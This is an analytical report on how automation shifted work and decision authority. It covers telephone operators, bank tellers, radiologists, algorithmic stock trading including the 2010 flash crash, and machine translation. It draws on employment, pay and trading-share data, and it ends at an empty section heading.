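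Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Nearly every other activity at AT&T depended on how operators did the seemingly narrow task of connecting calls, so the company had to adapt both its organization and the technology before the two could work together. Even then, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved or as service areas grew. The places that automated first therefore differed from those that automated later.

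*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines how the change affected workers. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised over half of the American telephone network, city by city. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women's employment in places that had just switched with places that had not. Nationwide shocks such as the Depression affected both groups, so they should not distort the comparison much. The researchers also used genealogical records to link individual women from one census to the next and find out what became of the operators.

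The switches eliminated most of the operators' jobs. Young women who reached working age afterwards were still about as likely to have a job as before. They went into clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, including some new categories of work. Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were already operators did worse, and ten years later were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped working.

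So the same event looks mild or severe depending on whom one follows. Employment figures for young women in a city would have shown little sign of trouble, because new entrants each year replaced the workers who had lost most. Something similar may be happening in banks. In *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, Kiernan describes entry-level posts giving way to hybrid jobs that demand digital and problem-solving skills, a change that hurts workers without degrees most. A sentinel for displacement has to track the same people over time as well as total employment, much as the HIV analysts had to track the same clinics.

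### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, he expected deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to outperform radiologists in five to ten years. Few forecasts about AI and work have been so specific, and its ten-year deadline has now passed.

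Hinton was largely right about what the machines could do. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and that radiology uses it more heavily than any other part of medicine. But *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. Data that CNN obtained from the jobs site Indeed show more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier.

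These figures refute the forecast, but they are weaker evidence that radiologists are safe. The recruitment comparison starts from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, which is a low base for hospitals. High pay can reflect a shortage of radiologists as well as growing demand, and one would expect a shortage if medical students had taken Hinton's advice. CNN also cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, but in 2012 the bureau also projected slight growth for tellers.

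Radiologists seem to have stayed employed for two main reasons. Demand for scans is rising, partly because the population is ageing, according to radiologists interviewed by CNN. Radiologists also do more than read images, such as advising other doctors and judging what a finding means for a particular patient. Licensing and liability may protect them too, by making it hard to sell a diagnosis that no doctor has signed.

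AuntMinnie's *The John Henry Generation* disputes the view that radiologists are secure. It predicts that AI will start as a second check on radiologists' work, then read scans alone at night and in emergency departments, then in ordinary daytime practice, and reach difficult specialities last. Radiologists would keep their jobs for some time but interpret a shrinking share of scans. A radiologist writing in The New Republic quotes the futurologist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Employment in 2026 cannot show whether radiologists are secure or are where tellers were in 2005, because it would look much the same in either case. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs generally as still in an "ATM phase". If so, employment figures should be good now, whatever happens later.

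### Four kinds of error

The table groups the mistakes by type. The telephone operator entry is hypothetical because it describes what someone might have inferred from the invention of the switch.

| Forecast or inference | What followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retail banking jobs could halve (1997) | Branches multiplied; teller numbers fell steeply only after 2010 | Wrong timing, ignored demand growth |
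| Tellers have survived automation (2010s) | 39% fewer tellers by 2025 | Wrong technology watched |
| Mechanical switches will soon replace operators (1880s) | AT&T began replacing them in the late 1910s | Wrong timing, wrong task boundary |
| Radiologists will be unnecessary in five to ten years (2016) | More jobs and high pay in 2025 | Wrong task boundary, ignored demand growth |

Radecki predicted that customers would deal with their banks remotely and that branches would close as a result. This is roughly what happened, only later and through smartphones instead of telephone centres. The forecast could be called good apart from its timing, but anyone whose prediction of job losses fails can say it was merely early. That is the easiest excuse to make, and no other is harder to test. A forecast without a deadline is therefore of little use as a warning, and Hinton deserves some credit for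 giving a deadline.

Forecasters draw the task boundary wrongly when they treat one task as the whole job, as Hinton did with reading scans, or treat a task as separate when other work depends on it, as happened with the switchboard. They can avoid both errors by listing what the workers do and who relies on it before asking what the machine can do. This is laborious but can be done in advance. AT&T's managers, for example, knew how much of the company depended on its operators.

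Demand growth is harder to foresee but easy to monitor, by counting branches for tellers and scans for radiologists. Employment is the volume of work multiplied by the labour each unit needs, and many of the bad forecasts came from people who followed only one of the two. The optimists about tellers made a version of this mistake when they treated the growth in branches as a lasting response to cheaper banking, although it depended on customers continuing to visit.

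Watching the wrong technology is the most serious of the four errors for anyone designing a sentinel. By 2010 the number of cash machines was no longer useful for predicting demand for tellers, and the device that mattered came from outside banking. Recognizing the new technology was not enough either. In its 2012 profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it still projected growth. The number of branch visits would have been a better indicator than a count of any machine, because it would have fallen whichever technology was keeping customers away.

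## Algorithmic trading in stock markets

Stock trading offers better evidence about letting machines make decisions than bank branches or telephone exchanges do. Banks gave machines some of a teller's tasks, but trading firms have also let programs make many of a trader's decisions. Exchanges record the resulting trades to the second or finer.

### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund's portfolio manager decides to sell a million shares in one company. A trader on the fund's dealing desk decides how to sell them. The trader can ask a broker to find a buyer for the whole block, enter orders by hand, or use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. Splitting the order helps hide it from other traders, who would lower their bids if they knew its size.

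The most popular execution algorithms in the United States in 2020 were implementation shortfall, VWAP and dark only, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich (2021). A VWAP algorithm aims for the day's volume-weighted average price, so it sells more when the market is busy. An implementation shortfall algorithm aims to stay close to the price at the moment the manager decided to sell, and balances the cost of selling fast against the risk that the price will move. A dark-only algorithm uses only venues that do not display orders publicly.

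A second program, the router, picks one of many venues for each small order. In 2025, 50.6% of American share volume traded away from the exchanges, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). On an exchange, a matching program pairs buyers with sellers. The buyer is often another program, run by a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the difference between its two prices.

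| Decision | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|
| What to buy or sell, and why | Fund manager, or a model that the fund's staff built |
| How much capital to risk | People |
| Which algorithm to use, and how urgently | Trader on the dealing desk |
| When to send each small order, at what size and price | Execution algorithm |
| Where to send it | Router |
| Whether to take the other side | Market maker's program, within limits that people set |
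| Whether to stop | People, or an automatic pause |

People exercise most of their authority over an algorithmic order before it starts. While it runs, they can watch it, change its settings or switch it off. Brokers' software also checks orders against risk limits before they reach the market. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper funded by the trading firm Knight Capital, warned that weak checks at poorly capitalised brokers could endanger the wider system.

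### Why algorithmic trading is the larger category

The pension fund's sale is algorithmic trading but not high-frequency trading. In 2012, a working group at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, listed four features of high-frequency trading: programs make the decisions for each transaction without human direction; the firm minimises delay, for example by placing its servers next to the exchange's; it has high-speed connections to the market; and it sends orders, quotes and cancellations at a high rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, this definition was not binding and American regulators had no legal definition.

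Few users of execution algorithms meet all four conditions. Skinner (2010), a commentator on banking, adds that high-frequency traders may hold shares for seconds or less, whereas algorithmic trading also includes medium- and long-term investors. Algorithmic trading's share of the market must therefore be at least as large as that of high-frequency trading. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms traded 92% of American share volume in 2019, while estimates for high-frequency trading between 2006 and 2018 ranged from 26% to 61%.

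The 92% figure can mislead because each trade has two sides. Individual investors accounted for 21% of American share volume in 2025, up from about 10% historically, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), and most of them presumably chose their own shares. About 92% of trades that year could still have had a program on at least one side, but that would not mean programs made 92% of the decisions.

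### How large are the shares?

The Congressional Research Service estimated that high-frequency trading made up roughly 55% of American share volume and 40% of European volume in 2016. But Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* that public American data do not identify high-frequency traders.

Researchers have mostly relied on a data set in which the Nasdaq exchange labelled the traders in 120 stocks. High-frequency traders' share of volume in these data can reasonably be measured in several ways. In 2009, averaged across stocks and days, they initiated 33% of volume by accepting a price someone else had posted, and they posted the price for 25%. High-frequency traders were on both sides of some trades, so they took part in between 33% and 58% of volume. If the two sides of each trade are counted separately, their share was 29%.

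Ibikunle and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the 2009 data to recognise high-frequency trading from public information such as the number of trades and the volume of waiting orders. They then used it to estimate daily high-frequency trading in 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to October 2023. Trading may have changed since 2009 in ways that make the model less accurate. They tested this with data from Euronext Paris, where a model trained on 2009 data predicted the observed activity in 2017 about as well as in 2010. This result is reassuring, but nobody has been able to make the same check for the 2020s.

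The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, ran into a problem of definition when it studied 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013, a sample described in CMS's *ESMA* (2014). One method counted only firms that identified themselves as high-frequency traders, which left out investment banks that also trade at high speed. The other looked at how orders behaved in each stock, including how long they lasted before the trader cancelled them. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* gives the results:

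| High-frequency share of | Counting self-identified firms | Counting fast order behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Estimates for the same month of trading therefore range from 24% to 76%. ESMA's later figure of around 60% for 2018 and 2019 is much higher than 24% or 43%, but some of the difference may come from yet another definition. EU supervisors still disagreed about the basic concepts in 2026, when ESMA issued guidance on what counts as algorithmic trading, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

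Many articles claim that algorithms handle 60 to 80% of American share trading, but there seems to be no measurement behind that range. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* gives 60–73% and credits a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements and estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg. But that survey covers currencies and over-the-counter derivatives, not shares. The figures 60% and 73% both appeared in a 2010 dispute, when Skinner criticised Wikipedia for quoting the consultancy Aite Group's figure of 73% for high-frequency firms and preferred a Reuters figure of about 60%. Somebody may have joined the two into a range and applied it to all algorithmic trading, though this is a guess.

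The 80% figure may come from futures. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated systems were on at least one side of nearly 80% of trading in currency futures between 2012 and 2014. But the report's summary describes the 80% as high-frequency trading, which is a much stronger claim.

### India's exchange records

The most recent measured figure for algorithms' share of trading comes from India, where the National Stock Exchange records how each order reaches it. Algorithms accounted for 57% of the value of cash share trading between April and June 2026, according to Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) in *Market Pulse*, the exchange's monthly review.

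| Share of cash turnover | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer-operated terminals | 62.8% | 24.8% | 21.1% |
| Servers at the exchange's site | 21.9% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Mobile apps | 1.1% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Other internet trading | 11.5% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Other channels | 2.8% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| *Algorithms, across all channels* | 39% | 55% | 57% |

The share of turnover traded through dealers' terminals fell by almost 42 percentage points, while the algorithms' share rose by only 18. Much of the dealers' business went to customers who now place their own orders by phone and still decide what to buy. Measuring automation by the decline of dealer terminals would therefore give a figure more than twice the algorithms' actual gain. Orders placed through terminals may also come from algorithms. In fiscal 2015 algorithms handled 39% of turnover, more than all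 the specialised electronic channels carried, so some of their orders must have come through terminals or ordinary internet accounts.

Algorithms' share of trading can also fall. In Indian equity derivatives, it rose from 50% of turnover in fiscal 2015 to 70% in fiscal 2025, then fell to 66% in fiscal 2026 as more people traded by phone. Patnaik and colleagues suggest that a higher transaction tax may partly explain a recent decline in trading from servers at the exchange's site, which was sharpest in index futures. If so, a government can still reduce algorithms' share by making frequent trading more expensive.

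All these figures weight trades by value. In June 2026, 0.3% of active investors accounted for 79.5% of cash turnover. Two-thirds of active investors traded less than 100,000 rupees each during the month and together made up 0.3% of turnover. Most people who trade shares in India could therefore have made every decision themselves without much effect on the 57% figure.

### Why programs took over

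Programs can trade only in electronic markets. On the old exchange floors, traders shouted or signalled their orders. In 1997, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched the E-mini, an electronic-only contract on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. It became the most heavily traded American product of its kind by dollar value, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

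Rule changes then encouraged more trading venues and smaller price increments. In 2001 American exchanges finished replacing fractions of a dollar with cents, which narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices that human market makers relied on for income. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, which generally stopped venues from executing orders at a worse price than another venue was displaying. Brokers therefore had to compare prices across many venues at once, which people are too slow to do. In Europe, the first MiFID directive opened national exchanges to similar competition in 2007.

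Exchange rules also reward speed directly. The E-mini market fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. A market maker with a slow connection therefore waits behind faster firms. When news makes its displayed price outdated, a faster firm can trade against that price before the market maker withdraws it. Each firm has to keep up with the fastest, even if the extra speed does little for investors. By 2016 this competition was reducing profits, according to research cited by the Congressional Research Service.

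Evidence from a deliberate delay supports this explanation. In July 2017 the small exchange NYSE Amex began delaying communications by 700 microseconds per round trip. Ibikunle and colleagues estimate that, in the stocks listed there, high-frequency traders' share of trading fell by 2.8% of its earlier level for trades they initiated and by 4.6% for trades in which they had posted the price. These declines are modest, partly because the estimates cover all venues and traders could move between them. Other researchers found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the delay, which may have raised costs for the exchange's customers.

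### Floors and dealing desks

Floor trading declined over several decades, and CME closed most of its futures pits in 2015. By the time the pandemic closed the floor of the New York Stock Exchange on 23 March 2020, share trading could continue without anyone there, and SIFMA (2020) examined whether the exchange was losing market share rather than whether it could operate.

Trading volumes are much easier to find than headcounts, so it is hard to tell how many people lost their jobs. In India, where phoning a dealer was the usual way to trade a decade ago, customers now often pay extra for it. Yet *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) cites a senior executive at a traditional brokerage who said that full-service brokers had more dealing staff than before because they had more clients. Older clients with large portfolios still like to speak to somebody. This is one executive's account, but it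 resembles the early history of bank tellers, when growing demand made up for the drop in work per customer.

Large American investors also still use human traders. Coalition Greenwich found in 2024 that the institutions paying the most commission sent 59% of their trading by value through algorithms. The share across all institutions was lower, and managers expected it to reach only 40% within three years. Human sales traders at brokers still handled more business than electronic channels. Even for program trades, in which an investor buys or sells a whole basket of shares, American managers executed only 46% electronically in 2024, according to Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends*.

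These figures are compatible with machines doing a high share of trading across the whole market. A sales trader who accepts an order by phone may then use an algorithm to execute it, and market makers' programs trade far more often than pension funds do. The people who remain work mostly at the start of an order, where someone has to judge how a large sale might affect the price.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

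On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. SEC and CFTC staff published their findings that September. The times below are in New York time and come from the official summary, as reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-mini contracts had fallen by 55% since the early morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. The same group had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took price and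 time into account.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Their rapid trading also raised total volume, which caused the fund's algorithm to sell faster. The algorithm used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7%.

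By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. Buyers returned, the exchange reopened with an auction, and prices began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising fast. The pause therefore worked by giving other traders time to respond, even though the original seller was still active.

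By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. Some worried that their data was wrong, while others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of market makers withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold. With so few real buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

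By about 3:00 most prices had returned to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. They did not cancel sales at half price, which fell short of that threshold.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the role of high-frequency traders in the crash, using confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified intermediaries, which bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

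In a second-by-second comparison, the relationship between price changes and changes in holdings was the same for the 16 fast accounts during the crash as on the days before, but it changed for slower market makers. So the fast programs did not suddenly start behaving differently. Together they had never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and in the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Under ordinary conditions, the fast traders' huge volume could easily have made them seem able to absorb far more.

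The official account of the crash's cause has been disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund had never sent orders that would execute immediately, but later research cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that about half were market orders, which do execute immediately. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation in 2015, alleging among other things that he had used programs to place large deceptive E-mini orders shortly before the crash.

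The crash is mixed evidence about human control. People had chosen the fund's algorithm when a better choice was available. People also stopped their own systems, reversed the worst trades and soon introduced new pauses for individual shares. But nobody could have judged the situation during the 14 seconds of frantic trading, so CME's staff had in effect made the decision to stop in advance, by building it into the software. A firm that switched off its program protected itself, but when many firms did so at once, they removed the buyers everyone else was relying on.

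The results were better in a longer crisis, the market turmoil of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ibikunle and colleagues found that gaps between buying and selling prices tended to be narrower when high-frequency traders posted more prices, and that this link became 28% stronger during the turmoil. This is a correlation based on estimates of the traders' activity, but it suggests that their behaviour in a crash lasting minutes is a poor guide to their behaviour over weeks.

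### Bonds, futures and commodities

Corporate bond trading has been harder to automate than share trading. A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds with different maturities and terms, many of which go days without a trade. Investors have traditionally asked several dealers for quotes, so there may be no continuous public price for a program to use. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved trading in debt less than in shares. In 2019 ESMA recorded a sudden jump in algorithmic bond trading, which doesn't fit with slow progress, but its data cover only trading venues and include all kinds of bonds, not just corporate ones.

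Futures trading also automated unevenly. Between October 2012 and October 2014, automated systems took part in nearly 80% of American trading in currency futures, 67% in interest rate futures and 62% in share index futures, according to the Congressional Research Service. The share was 47% for metals and energy and 38% for agricultural products. Standardised contracts and electronic venues were evidently not enough to make automation equally common across these markets. Automation may have been lower in farm products because knowledge of harvests or storage matters more there, and because fast programs have fewer related markets in which to exploit price differences, but the figures do not test either explanation.

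In India's commodity derivatives market, the share of turnover that goes through dealer terminals is a poor guide to automation. Terminals carried 79% of turnover in fiscal 2026, more than three times their share in cash equities. Between April and June 2026 their share dropped to 56%, while that of mobile apps rose from 10% to 31%. Patnaik and colleagues' figures put algorithms at 66–73% of commodity turnover in fiscal 2020 to 2023, when terminals carried at least 95% of it. The algorithms' share then fell to 33% in fiscal 2024 and 29% in fiscal 2026, before recovering to 43% between April and June 2026. By this measure, commodity derivatives were more automated than cash equities in fiscal 2020, when algorithms handled 51% of cash turnover, and less automated by fiscal 2025.

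### Machine learning and language models

The algorithm in the flash crash followed a simple rule. A machine learning system derives its rule from past data, and its owner may not be able to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar market. In February 2026 ESMA referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading and included it in its guidance for supervisors. WatersTechnology reports that the bond trading platform MarketAxess has an AI pricing engine called CP+. Machine learning is well suited to pricing bonds because many of them have no recent trade to go by.

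No exchange or regulator seems to publish the share of trades in which machine learning or a language model made the decision. The statistics don't distinguish orders produced by fixed rules from those produced by learned ones. Language models are too slow for trading in which microseconds matter. They are better suited to work that people have kept doing for longer, such as reading company reports, proposing trades and writing the trading programs. If language models take over the choice of what to buy, the recorded algorithmic share may hardly change, because programs already execute so many of the orders.

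## Machine translation

Machine translation is software that turns text in one language into text in another. It has existed since the 1950s, but funding fell after an influential American review, the ALPAC report, questioned in 1966 whether it could ever work. Machine translation reached the public through free online services, above all Google Translate, launched in 2006. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users.

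A finished translation doesn't record whether a person or a machine chose each word, whereas India's stock exchange records whether an order came from an algorithm. The best clues to who decides are how agencies organise the work, what they pay for and how much time that pay allows translators to spend.

### From translating to checking

People who translate from scratch decide what the original means and how to express it, and can ask the client about an unclear passage. They have long used software in this work. Since 1997, for example, the European Commission has given its translators a tool that retrieves similar passages from earlier translations. But human translators wrote or approved those passages, and the translator using the tool chooses whether to reuse them.

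Post-editing is paid human correction of a machine translation. An agency runs the text through a machine translation system and sends the draft to a translator, who compares it with the original and corrects it. The translator may still rewrite any sentence. But somebody else has decided to start from a machine's draft, and the draft supplies an answer to every question of wording before the translator has thought about it. By 2024 post-editing was the dominant way of producing translations, according to a market report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?*

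Some clients now publish machine output without any review, though they still decide which texts to treat this way and which system to use. Sometimes the reader even decides whether to translate. Cedefop's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2025*, for example, is in English, and the EU agency's website lets German visitors translate the page about it with a click. The agency may never see the German text they read.

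All three ways of working exist side by side. In China, companies complete nearly 30% of translation tasks with technology alone and about 40% by post-editing, according to the head of a Beijing translation school quoted in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). He added that no reputable publisher prints raw machine translation, so the choice of method evidently depends on the text.

Improvements in machine translation can make the reviewer's job harder. Since about 2016, translation systems have used neural networks, which produce much more natural sentences than older methods. Colliander reports experts' warnings that the more natural the text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Reviewers can use clumsy phrasing to locate errors, but they have no such clue when a smooth sentence is missing a "not". Colliander also finds that more and more buyers are considering doing without a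 human reviewer.

### What post-editing pays

*How AI has de-skilled translation*, published in the Financial Times in June 2026, described pay cuts when agencies switched to post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had roughly halved their per-word rates.

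At $1.50 a minute, a subtitler has to work 3.3 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Agencies expect post-editing to be faster, but translators told the newspaper that careful checking is slow because they have to read two texts at once. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called it two or three times harder than translating.

This affects decision authority as well as income. A post-editor has the formal right to change every sentence, but agencies pay by the word or the minute, so each change takes time that earns nothing extra. That gives the post-editor a financial reason to leave the machine's wording alone. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse such work and that less skilled people are replacing them. If so, the right to overrule the machine is passing to people who are less able to tell when to use it.

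These accounts come from translators whom one journalist interviewed for a book, and unhappy translators may have been keener to talk. Surveys give a more mixed picture. In *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to complete a questionnaire, and 175 did. More of them agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating to post-editing, and many reported losing work or having clients who insisted on AI tools. Mixed feelings about AI in the profession were more common (44%) than positive feelings or negative ones. Of those who answered the question, 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI.

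Bowker and Rodrigues compare their results with a 2024 British survey of translators' working lives, which had more direct questions about control. Its 381 respondents were fairly satisfied overall, and 66% expected to stay in the profession for at least five years, but their average score for control at work was below neutral. Those who did more post-editing reported less control and thought their pay less fair. Post-editing may not be the cause, since translators willing to do it tended to have less than ten years' experience, and newcomers probably have less control whether or not they post-edit. Neither survey measured how often post-editors let machine errors through, which would be much better evidence about who really decides.

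### The Frey and Llanos-Paredes study

The best-known estimate of machine translation's effect on jobs comes from *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), which compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Google Translate as a mobile app in 2010. The app was available everywhere at once, but interest in it varied by region, so the paper uses regional interest to measure exposure to machine translation. Jobs for translators and interpreters grew more slowly where interest was higher.

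This simple comparison could mislead. A city with many recent immigrants, for instance, might have both more interest in Google Translate and an unusual market for translators. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the tool and can affect translators' jobs only through that use. Any difference in jobs that follows such a factor should be due to the tool. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where the tool should have had no effect. Both checks supported the original result.

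Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, estimates that about 28,000 more new translator jobs would have appeared nationally between 2010 and 2023 if machine translation had been used less. The figure is an estimated shortfall in new jobs, not a count of dismissals, so much of it may consist of people who were never hired.

The study also looked at millions of job advertisements in other fields. Where people used machine translation more, demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German weakened. The effect was smaller in IT and engineering. These employers wanted workers such as bilingual nurses or sales staff rather than translators, so the result is useful evidence on whether a change in one trade reaches others. But it doesn't show that translators gave an early warning, because the same tool affected both groups over the same period,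 and nothing in the published summaries suggests that translators lost jobs first.

The study's measure of exposure, local searches for Google Translate, is open to criticism. Correa Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, reports an objection from Gabriel Fairman, the founder of the translation company wxrks, that these searches do not reflect how the industry works. Fairman has a commercial interest in the subject, but his objection has merit. Translations are easily sent online, so a translator in Ohio may depend on clients in California, whose habits a local measure would miss. The study probably understates the effect of machine translation if local searches are only loosely related to its use by translators' clients. If the searches instead reflect something else that harmed translators, the study overstates the effect unless its instrumental variable removes the problem.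 No statistical test can fully establish that an instrument affects the outcome only through the measured exposure.

The national total of 28,000 missing jobs rests on a further assumption, because comparing places measures only how much worse translators did where interest in Google Translate was high than where it was low. It does not directly measure what would have happened without Google Translate anywhere, just as comparisons between American cities could not isolate the effect of cash machines that spread nationwide. The total is too high if some of the missing jobs moved to places with less interest in the tool, and too low if Google Translate reduced demand for translators everywhere. It also includes little of the effect of chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the period ends in 2023.

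*Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* avoids the problem of geography by comparing languages. Google introduced neural translation for some languages and not others. On a major freelancing platform, translation jobs dropped considerably for the languages it covered, and standardised work was affected more than creative work. Two different designs therefore give similar results, although a freelancing platform is only one part of the market.

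### Translator employment by 2026

For a while, translation looked like another occupation that had survived automation. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (June 2024) asked why so many translation jobs remained. Chemjobber (2023), a blog about jobs in chemistry, had called the employment picture broadly good news, partly because some courts and agencies require a human expert to sign off translations. The blog also noted that translators' wages had stagnated for a decade, which turned out to be more informative than the employment picture.

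The Financial Times found in 2026 that the number of interpreters and translators in the US rose steeply until about 2010, then grew very slowly as Google Translate became popular. Their pay relative to the average for all workers peaked at about the same time. The number of jobs fell markedly only in the last five years, and translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. Their typical wages are consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

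Relative pay therefore began to decline about ten years before the number of jobs did, so anyone tracking both would have had a long warning. Pay would not have given that warning for bank tellers, whose relative pay rose while their jobs disappeared, so it is worth tracking but unreliable on its own.

These figures cover employees but not freelancers, who probably fared worse because they have no long-term contracts. New translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times.

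Some employers have cut translation staff much faster than the national figures suggest. CNN reported in 2026 that the International Monetary Fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50. That 75% fall is from only one organisation, and a staff count doesn't show how much of the work went to outside contractors.

China's official count of translation industry output has another gap, because it leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Output shrank in 2025, but about 6.87 million people still worked in translation, and their number was growing by 0.9% a year. Some of the apparent decline may be work that moved to firms the official figure doesn't cover.

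The supply of future translators is also weakening. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the best-known translation schools, plans to end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. In a Quebec survey, nearly half of the 48 translators in a position to supervise student work placements had become less willing or unwilling to do so. The group is small, but a shortage of trainees would eventually matter for control as well as jobs, because people need to translate well to recognise a bad machine translation.

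### The European Commission's 99.7%

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes counts of both human and machine translation. Its translation department produced 2,499,000 pages in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). Its machine translation service, eTranslation, processed about 890 million pages in the same year, up from 19 million in 2017. Treating every page equally, the machine's volume share was:

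890 / (890 + 2.5) = 0.997

By page count, machines do 99.7% of the translation. In 2024 eTranslation delivered over two million pages on an average day, nearly as many as the department produced in the whole year.

The two counts measure different services, though. The department works mostly for the Commission. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) lists eTranslation's users as EU institutions, public administrations, universities, small businesses, charities and others, with almost 125,000 registered users outside the EU institutions. Organisations can also connect their websites and software to it, so the count may include pages that nobody specifically asked to have translated. Much of this text would never have gone to a human translator, because nobody would have paid for it.

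The Commission says people use raw machine output either to get the gist of a text or as a first draft for a human translator. An official who wants to know whether a letter in Estonian is urgent can tolerate a few errors. The department's pages have to meet a stricter standard, because about 57% of its work is for EU law-making and every language version of an EU law has the same legal effect. A mistranslated condition in the Polish version could change what a Polish court requires. That 57% includes proposals as well as law in force, but the legally binding texts are in the department's 0.3%.

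The streams also overlap. Translators in the department can choose to use eTranslation's output, so a page may count once as machine translation and again, after correction, as the department's work. If a translator accepts the machine's wording in a directive, the machine has influenced a legal text, but the page still counts as human work. The 99.7% figure therefore overstates the machine's share of important decisions and may also miss some of its influence. eTranslation also depends on human translators, because the Commission trains it on a database of past translations to which EU translators add hundreds of thousands of passages every day.

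The machine share is also a poor measure of change. In 2022 eTranslation handled 176 million pages and the department about 2.5 million, so the machine share was already 98.6%. Machine output then grew fivefold in three years, but the share rose by only about one percentage point. Most of the growth came in 2024, when machine output rose from 197 million to 764 million pages. The department's own output in 2025 was about the same as in 2022, so the extra machine pages did not replace its work.

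### Fewer staff, more pages

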